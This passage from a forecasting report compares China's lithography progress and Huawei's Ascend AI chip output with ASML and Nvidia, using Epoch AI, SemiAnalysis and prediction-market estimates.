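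ASML shipped its first commercial DUV machine in 1991 and its first immersion machine 13 years later, in 2004. Adding 13 years to SMEE's 2011 date gives 2024, and Yuliangsheng's immersion prototype was in testing in 2025. By this rough comparison, China roughly matched ASML's pace from DUV to immersion, though a different company made the second step and China had a known path to follow.

### The first Chinese immersion machines

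About a month after the forecast, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported on 27 July 2026 that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun making immersion machines and planned to make about five in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027. Potkin (2026), reporting for Reuters, identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, which had absorbed teams from leading Chinese lithography start-ups. ASML's shares fell more than 7% that day.

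The June forecast was for large-scale use at 7 nm, which the news does not show, although ChinaTechNews' *Mid-2030s at the earliest* (2026) treated the forecast as if it had already failed. Five machines are about 4% of the roughly 130 immersion systems that ASML deploys in a typical year, and 20 would be about 15%. The first ones are going to SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT for validation on production lines, not for volume output. Nobody has published their speed or overlay, so it is unclear whether they would meet INFER's threshold of 140 wafers an hour.

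The news of Aishengna's machine justifies moving the DUV estimate somewhat earlier. AI Futures Project had expected a Yuliangsheng machine comparable to ASML's 2009 NXT:1950i to reach production in 2027. If Aishengna's machine matches that standard, it arrived a year sooner, and adding the six to nine years that ASML took from there gives an estimate of 2032 to 2035. But Tom's Hardware says the machine can reportedly reach 7 nm through multipatterning. That would put it level with ASML's 2015 NXT:1980Di, which came only three years before TSMC's 7 nm production, and the same method would give 2029. The 2029 date is hard to credit without performance figures, but it shows how much the estimate depends on which older ASML machine one compares it with.

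Another reason for caution is that Aishengna may depend on foreign lasers or lenses, which would leave it exposed to the export controls it is meant to escape. Tom's Hardware noted that the Chinese company RSLaser has a prototype laser with the right wavelength for 90 nm and 65 nm machines, generations behind what an immersion machine needs.

A less demanding Metaculus question, *Will a Chinese-made ArFi lithography machine be used in volume production* (2023), resolves yes if one such machine is in volume use anywhere before 2028. The community forecast was 68% in a copy stored in October 2024 and 80% in September 2025. By 5 June 2026 it had fallen to 37%, but the short title on that copy gives the deadline as 2026, which may have misled some forecasters. Machines are due at three chipmakers before the end of 2026, so 37% now looks low for the original deadline.

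### How far wording explains the EUV forecasts

Forecasts for Chinese EUV range from 2027 to 2044, but they are not forecasts of the same event.

| Forecast | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, June 2026 | China makes a "fully functional" EUV machine | Median 12 May 2027 |
| Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, March 2026 | "Pre-commercial" EUV machines | By 2030 |
| INFER, November 2024 | EUV machine capable of 90 wafers an hour | 45% before 2030 |
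| Metaculus, June 2026 | A Chinese firm markets an EUV machine | 90% before 2033 |
| Metaculus, June 2026 | A Chinese foundry uses EUV in volume production | 87% before 2033 |
| AI Futures Project, June 2026 | Large-scale commercial use at 5 nm | 2037–2044 |

The earliest date comes from Metaculus' *When will China manufacture extreme ultraviolet lithography equipment domestically?* (2023). Its criteria depend on the phrase "fully functional EUV lithography machine", which AI Futures Project considers ambiguous because a single prototype might qualify many years before a commercial machine. The median forecast was 19 June 2027 in September 2025, before Reuters described the Shenzhen prototype, and had moved only five weeks by June 2026, so forecasters do not seem to have counted the prototype. The middle half of the September forecasts ran from March 2026 to August 2030, a range wide enough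 to fit several interpretations of the phrase. Reuters' sources expected the prototype to produce working chips in 2028 or 2030.

Patel's forecast is also more modest than it sounds. ASML had machines that could be called pre-commercial from 2006 to 2019, so China could have such machines in 2030 and still be years from commercial production. Patel also expected fully domestic DUV machines by 2030. That forecast is about where the parts come from, not how many machines China will have or whether they will be good enough for 7 nm.

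Wording explains much less of the gap between the Metaculus forecast of volume production and ASML's record. In *Will a Chinese fab have a volume production process that uses EUV*, the probability was 80% in October 2024, 90% in September 2025 and 87% in June 2026, with 51 forecasters. The question's title does not require a Chinese-made machine, so a relaxation of the export controls could produce a yes. It also does not require 5 nm chips or a large fleet of machines. But ASML took 11 to 13 years to get from its demonstration machines to the first commercial production of any kind, in 2019. The same interval, counted from the 2025 prototype, would end between 2036 and 2038. To meet the question's deadline with its own machines, China would have to get from prototype to production in about seven years.

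That copy, from 5 June, also gives lower odds for SMIC's nodes than a copy of Metaculus from 8 June. It gives 75% instead of 90% for 3 nm before 2030, and 21% instead of 76% for a density above 150 MTr/mm² by 2027. The lower odds fit SMIC's measured progress much better. Both copies give 87% for EUV, so that forecast is optimistic whichever copy is right.

Following a known path could save China several years, but a forecast of 87% allows very little chance of delays from the light source, the mirrors or the chemicals. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reported in October that the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex had shown a 15-watt light source with a claimed 90% of its content from China. Production machines need a few hundred watts, and the source was three to five years from mass production. Even on that schedule, it would be ready between late 2029 and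 late 2031. Engineers would then have one to three years before the Metaculus deadline to build it into a complete machine and get a foundry to make chips for sale with it.

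## Forecasts of the performance and volume of Huawei's Ascend chips

Huawei relies on SMIC's weaker process to make its Ascend AI chips, but it can partly compensate by putting more silicon in each chip, linking more chips together or making more of them. How far it trails Nvidia therefore depends on the measure used. Most figures in the table come from Epoch AI's 2026 report on Huawei. The system speeds are the number of chips multiplied by the peak speed per chip in Blablová and Rahman's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (2025), which is also the source for the result of DeepSeek's tests. One PFLOP/s is a million billion calculations per second.

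| Measure | Huawei | Nvidia | Nvidia's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed per chip (4-bit numbers) | Ascend 950: 2 PFLOP/s | B300: 13.5 PFLOP/s | 6.75× |
| Memory bandwidth per chip | Ascend 950DT: 4 TB/s | B300: 8 TB/s | 2× |
| Peak speed of a linked system (16-bit numbers) | 384 Ascend 910Cs: 289 PFLOP/s | 72 B200s: 162 PFLOP/s | 0.56× |
| Speed in DeepSeek's tests | Ascend 910C: 60% of an H100 | H100 | 1.7× |
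| Units in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | 3.9× |
| Total computing power in 2026 | 0.88 million H100-equivalents | 23 million H100-equivalents | 26× |

Peak speed also depends on the length of the numbers, because a chip can process shorter numbers faster. The 910C reaches 0.75 PFLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and has no native support for shorter ones. The newer 950 reaches 1 PFLOP/s with 8-bit numbers and 2 PFLOP/s with 4-bit numbers. Under US export rules, a chip's score is its speed multiplied by number length, which gives about 12,000 for the 910C and 8,000 for the 950. McGuire used this measure in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, and concluded that Huawei's next chip would be weaker than its current one. The 950 would still be faster for models that tolerate 8-bit numbers.

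### What the 910B and 910C seemed to show

Huawei released the 910B in 2022, and in 2023 Baidu ordered more than a thousand for about 200 servers. According to TechPowerUp, the market research firm TrendForce conjectured that SMIC made the chip on N+2, the process used for the Kirin 9000S. The 910B had 38% of the H100's 16-bit speed at about 36% of its price.

The 910C joins two such dies in one package and doubles the speed. Early in 2025 the Financial Times presented it as a direct competitor to the H100, and industry insiders believed SMIC was manufacturing it, according to TechPowerUp. If they were right, SMIC had gone in two years from making a phone chip to making a data-centre processor with three quarters of the H100's peak speed.

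Much of the silicon came from Taiwan. Huawei used shell companies to order 910B dies from TSMC, as Tom's Hardware's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* explains. Huawei also obtained roughly $500 million of TSMC's 7 nm wafers through the Chinese firm Sophgo in 2024. Epoch AI also cites a teardown of the 910C that found logic dies from TSMC and HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix.

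In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, written for SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) put the number of TSMC dies at more than 2.9 million. They counted 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, mostly 910Bs with one die each, and expected 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs with two dies each. Those chips would need roughly two million dies, before packaging losses, so TSMC's dies could have supplied both years' output. SMIC also made Ascend dies, but outsiders don't know how many went into finished chips. McGuire thought it possible that SMIC had made few or none, while Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs.

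The 910C remains good evidence that Huawei can design a competitive processor. It is much weaker evidence that SMIC can make large dies in quantity, and no evidence that China can make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) it uses. Patel and colleagues estimated that China had acquired 13 million HBM stacks, including seven million from Samsung in the month between the announcement and enforcement of the American controls. At eight stacks per chip, the total is enough for 1.6 million 910Cs.

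### Estimates of how many chips Huawei makes

The estimates for 2025 differ by a factor of four. The lowest is the US Commerce Department's, as McGuire reports it. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* relays a Bloomberg report on Huawei's plans.

| Source | Ascend chips in 2025 | Ascend chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, June 2025 | 200,000 (all Chinese AI chips) | – |
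| Blablová and Rahman, July 2025 (reported target) | 400,000 | – |
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 805,000 | 250,000–300,000, using only Chinese HBM |
| Bloomberg, 2025 | about 300,000 (910C only) | 600,000 (910C only) |
| McGuire, December 2025 | 400,000 or 800,000 | 1 million or 2 million |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 800,000 | 1.5 million |

McGuire's "aggressive" case of 800,000 Ascend chips for 2025 was close to the best-documented estimate available, SemiAnalysis's forecast of 805,000. McGuire called 800,000 double the highest public estimate and credited SemiAnalysis with only 200,000 to 300,000. SemiAnalysis had already published its 805,000 forecast by then, and its range of 250,000 to 300,000 was for 2026.

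The discovery of foreign parts in Ascend chips did not lower estimates of past output, because Huawei had sold the chips regardless of who made the dies. But it made forecasts for 2026 depend on what would happen when those parts ran out. Patel and colleagues expected output to fall unless Huawei found more foreign HBM, while Epoch AI's figures have it nearly doubling. The two agree closely on the supply of Chinese HBM, which Epoch AI thinks could be enough for about 240,000 chips in 2026. The difference in total output comes from leftover stock, smuggling and a new chip that needs no HBM. SemiAnalysis had considered cheaper memory but dismissed it as unsuitable for leading language models.

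Epoch AI's total may be somewhat high. It implies about three million logic dies in 2026, though many are smaller than the 910C's. SemiWiki reported that Huawei earlier planned for at most 1.6 million dies, including inventory. In support of Epoch AI's total, the Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips.

### What the forecasting platforms asked

Metaculus' *Will a Chinese firm make a large order of domestic AI chips* (2024) closes on 31 December 2026. Manifold's *Will a Chinese firm make a large order of domestic AI chips*, a mirror of the question on a play-money market, requires a credible report that a company headquartered in China has ordered more than 20,000 AI chips that are "domestically designed and fabricated". The Metaculus forecast was 95% in October 2024, 99% in January 2025 and 99.9% in November 2025, when it had 49 forecasters. Manifold traders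 put the probability at 95% in 2025.

Because of the word "fabricated", an order for chips with TSMC dies might not count. The crowd still stayed close to certain after Huawei's use of TSMC became known, which was reasonable by 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* reports that Huawei expected $12 billion in AI chip revenue that year, based on existing orders for the 950PR, a version of the 950. Even at $20,000 each, 20,000 chips would be only a thirtieth of that revenue.

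Forecasters were less sure that Chinese companies would place a large order for foreign chips. The forecast on Metaculus' companion question on American and allied chips (2024) was 31% in October 2024 and ended at 50%. The question had resolved yes by January 2025.

Metaculus' *If at least one frontier AI model has been trained by a Chinese firm* bears more directly on whether Ascend chips are good enough. It asks whether a Chinese frontier model will have been trained primarily on Chinese chips before 2027, and applies only if a Chinese firm has trained a frontier model at all. The forecast rose from 54% in October 2024 to 71% in January 2025. It was probably near 85% in early September 2025, judging by the threshold in Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 85.00% on 2025-09-12* (2025). By 7 November it was 80%, with 43 forecasters, according to a copy of HamishL's *Will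 China publicly sell domestic AI accelerators to Russia by 2030?* (2025). The snapshots are too far apart to tie the small drop to any one piece of news.

Chinese developers had done little large-scale training on domestic chips before the question opened. Blablová and Rahman found that more than 90% of 130 Chinese language models released from 2017 to 2024 had used Western hardware. The first model reportedly trained only on Chinese chips, iFlytek's Spark 3.5, came out in January 2024. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends, Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still could not complete a training run and returned to Nvidia chips. A forecaster who gave 80% was therefore assuming fast improvement or a broad definition of a frontier model.

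Neither Metaculus nor the RAND Forecasting Initiative appears to have asked directly when an Ascend chip would match an Nvidia one. The nearest candidate, Metaculus' *When will a Chinese organization train a large model on GPUs* (2023), sets a speed threshold about twice that of the 910C, but its title would allow Nvidia chips. Manifold did ask directly, in *Will China develop domestic GPU with comparable performance to NVIDIA H100*, but required only that a Chinese company announce a comparable chip by the end of 2025. The price fell from 86% in April 2025 to 50% in December. On 20 December the market's creator indicated that a Huawei announcement would resolve it yes, yet it resolved no on 2 January 2026. The market had only 22 traders and loose criteria, so it is better evidence that parity is hard to define than of Huawei's capability.

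A stricter version, Manifold's *Will any China-domestic AI chip reach ≥80% of NVIDIA H100 perf*, requires a public benchmark result by the end of 2026. Its probability was 14% in May, with two traders.

### Epoch AI's model for 2026

Epoch AI builds its estimate from the memory available for each chip. Huawei split the 950 into two versions with the same logic dies. The 950PR is for reading a user's prompt, which takes a lot of calculation but relatively little memory traffic. It has a bandwidth of 1.6 TB/s and probably uses LPDDR, which is cheaper than HBM and which the Chinese manufacturer CXMT already makes in volume. The 950DT is for writing the answer, which requires the chip to read the model's weights repeatedly. It needs HBM and has a bandwidth of 4 TB/s.

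A chip's H100-equivalent is its speed relative to the H100's, measured at 8-bit precision, or at 16-bit for the 910C. A 950 equals 0.51 H100s and a 910C equals 0.76.

| Chip | Source of memory | Units | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | LPDDR or similar, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 379,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled by 2025 | 430,000 | 327,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 121,000 |
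| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |

The rows add up to 0.87 million H100-equivalents, almost the same as Epoch AI's estimate of 0.88 million. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips are equivalent to 23 million H100s, or 3.9 per chip, compared with 0.59 for the average Ascend. Nvidia makes 3.9 times as many chips as Huawei, and its average chip is 6.6 times as fast, so the total computing power of its chips is 26 times as large. Even at the ends of Epoch AI's confidence intervals most favorable to Huawei, Huawei's total is only 6% of Nvidia's.

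The figures for smuggled HBM are the least certain. Epoch AI estimated them from unusual revenue growth at two Samsung distributors, CoAsia and Faraday. It treated the excess revenue as sales of HBM to China at $15 per gigabyte and assumed that 80% of that HBM went to Huawei. Epoch AI calls the result highly speculative. Excluding all foreign HBM would reduce the total in the table to about 0.5 million H100-equivalents, or 2% of Nvidia's output.

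Epoch AI's headline figure for domestic production, around 1% through 2028, is lower because it counts only chips with Chinese HBM and so excludes the 950PR. The figure is a fair measure of Huawei's supply of general-purpose AI chips, but it understates what Huawei can make with Chinese parts.

### From a memory shortage to a performance gap

HBM is the tightest constraint in 2026. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimated that with unlimited HBM, Huawei could have made more than five million 910Cs that year instead of 300,000. They put SMIC's advanced capacity at 60,000 wafers a month. Each 910C uses two dies, and about 80 dies fit on a wafer, so at an assumed yield of 40%, five million chips would take about 26,000 wafers a month. That is less than half of SemiAnalysis's capacity estimate, but more than the 20,000 a month that LaPedus reported for mid-2025. If actual capacity is closer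 to LaPedus's figure, the supply of logic dies would become a constraint soon after HBM stopped being one.

Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to ease. It uses SemiAnalysis' estimates that CXMT will increase the number of wafers it devotes to HBM each month from 5,000 at the end of 2025 to 30,000 in 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. In its forecast, Huawei gets 75% of the resulting HBM in 2026 and 65% in 2028, as other Chinese designers compete for it. XMC, a smaller maker, produces a tenth as much HBM as CXMT, all for Huawei. Finished chips follow the wafers by five months.

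On these assumptions, Nvidia's supply of usable HBM falls from 73 times Huawei's domestic supply in 2026 to 11 times in 2028. But Nvidia's chips also do more calculation per gigabyte of memory, and that advantage grows from 2.7 times to 9 times. Together, these mean Nvidia would produce roughly 200 times as much computing power as Huawei could with Chinese HBM in 2026, and 100 times as much in 2028. In 2028, Huawei would make about one million H100-equivalents with Chinese HBM, compared with nearly 100 million for Nvidia.

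The 2028 gap depends heavily on Nvidia's Rubin Ultra, which Epoch AI assumes will carry 256 GB of memory, though early reports said 1 TB. If each chip carried 1 TB and ran at the same speed, Nvidia could make only about a quarter as many from the same amount of HBM, and the gap would fall to around 25-fold. Epoch AI's own range extends down to a gap not much above 20-fold.

Huawei plans to double the performance of its Ascend chips with the 960 in late 2027 and again with the 970 in late 2028. The 960 stays on SMIC's N+3 process, and the 970 will probably move to N+4, which increases transistor density by only about 20%. Unless the design becomes more efficient, the 970 will need about 3.3 times as much logic silicon as the 950, or some 2,700 mm² per chip.

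Large dies yield poorly, which makes that much silicon hard to produce. Epoch AI illustrates this with the Kirin 9020, a 137 mm² phone chip, and an assumed yield of 70%. With randomly scattered defects, the defect density D follows from

e^(−1.37 × D) = 0.70, so D ≈ 0.26 per cm²

At 800 mm² the yield is then e^(−8 × 0.26), or about 12%. The 950's 400 mm² dies would yield about 35%. Joining many small dies avoids the worst losses in the foundry but makes packaging harder, and a failed package wastes everything in it.

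LogicFolding, Huawei's method of stacking logic dies, has the same problem. If Huawei bonded untested dies in pairs, about half of the phone-sized stacks would have two good dies, but only 1% to 2% of the 800 mm² stacks would. Testing dies before bonding would avoid much of this loss, though each die would then have to be placed individually. Huawei plans to practise on phone chips before using LogicFolding in an Ascend chip, the 990, in 2030. Nvidia reportedly plans to use stacked dies in its Feynman chips in 2028, on TSMC's much denser A16 process.

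Epoch AI offers only a rough scenario for 2030. It assumes that China processes two million memory wafers a month, well above the 1.4 million in one existing estimate, and devotes 30% of them to HBM. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, or 12% to 18% of what Nvidia makes in 2028. The scenario also relies on guessed specifications for the Ascend 980. Smuggled HBM could help sooner, but even if Huawei obtained ten times its domestic supply this way in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output that year.

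McGuire reached a similar conclusion by a simpler method, multiplying assumed production numbers by the chip speeds on the two companies' roadmaps. In the high case, where Huawei makes four million Ascends in 2027, its output of computing power falls from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027. In the median case it falls to 1%. McGuire and SemiAnalysis both argue for strict export controls, and all three forecasts draw on overlapping reports about Huawei's suppliers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they were independent. But the gap is large enough that doubling Huawei's output would not change the conclusion.

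### The evidence in Huawei's favour

In July 2025 Blablová and Rahman found that the gap between Chinese and Western chips was narrowing. The best Western chip was about ten times as fast as the best Chinese one in 2018, and that ratio had since fallen to three. Memory bandwidth was growing by 24% a year on Chinese chips and 13% on others, which suggested parity in bandwidth as early as the next generation. But Huawei's next generation, the Ascend 950DT, has half the bandwidth of Nvidia's B300.

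The earlier trend also depended on manufacturing in Taiwan. TSMC made the 910A, Huawei's best chip in 2019, and supplied dies for the 910B and 910C. Biren's BR100, whose stated specifications briefly led the world in 2022, never reached volume production because Biren lost access to TSMC. The trend is therefore a poor basis for forecasting the chips Huawei can make with SMIC, although it reflects Chinese chip design well.

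Linked systems are probably Huawei's strongest area. Its CloudMatrix 384 beats Nvidia's 72-chip rack on total peak speed by using more than five times as many chips. The Atlas 950 SuperPoD, due in the last quarter of 2026, links up to 8,192 chips. Huawei can't give every pair of chips in such a large system a full-speed connection, so performance depends on software that keeps heavy traffic between neighbouring chips. One promising use is running a model divided into many specialised parts, or experts, only a few of which work on each word. Spread over thousands of chips, such a model sends many tiny messages, which suit Huawei's network. Epoch AI notes that Huawei has not published the measurements needed to judge the system.

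Production volume also limits this strategy, because one SuperPoD uses as many chips as about 21 CloudMatrix systems. Even in McGuire's high case, Huawei could build only about 600 SuperPoDs by 2027, while Nvidia would make almost 300,000 rack-sized systems.

The comparison is more favourable to Huawei after adjusting for price. If the 950DT costs $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, and the B300 costs $40,000, both provide 0.2 GB/s of memory bandwidth per dollar. The B300 still offers 3.4 times as much 4-bit computing speed per dollar, but bandwidth often matters more when a model is generating text. Huawei has not published a price for the 950DT, so these results depend on Epoch AI's assumption.

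Real use is the best test of the chips' software. In October 2025, Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reported that Chinese companies had begun to run strong open models on Ascend and Cambricon chips, and to train some on domestic hardware. Epoch AI also finds that Chinese laboratories are using more domestic chips, but that they still use Nvidia hardware when they can get it. Running a finished model is also easier than training one, and DeepSeek's R2 attempt failed at the training stage.

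The investment research firm Bernstein has the most optimistic supply forecast. It expects Chinese AI chip supply to overtake domestic demand possibly by 2028, according to Wccftech's *China AI Chip Output Is Expected to Far Exceed Domestic Demand*. McGuire expects the shortage to get worse because demand for computing power is growing exponentially. Bernstein's forecast compares the output of all Chinese chipmakers with demand from Chinese buyers, so it can be right even if Huawei remains far behind Nvidia. But if Chinese developers tried to match American spending on computing power, the output that Epoch AI and McGuire expect could not meet their demand, and Bernstein's forecast would be wrong.
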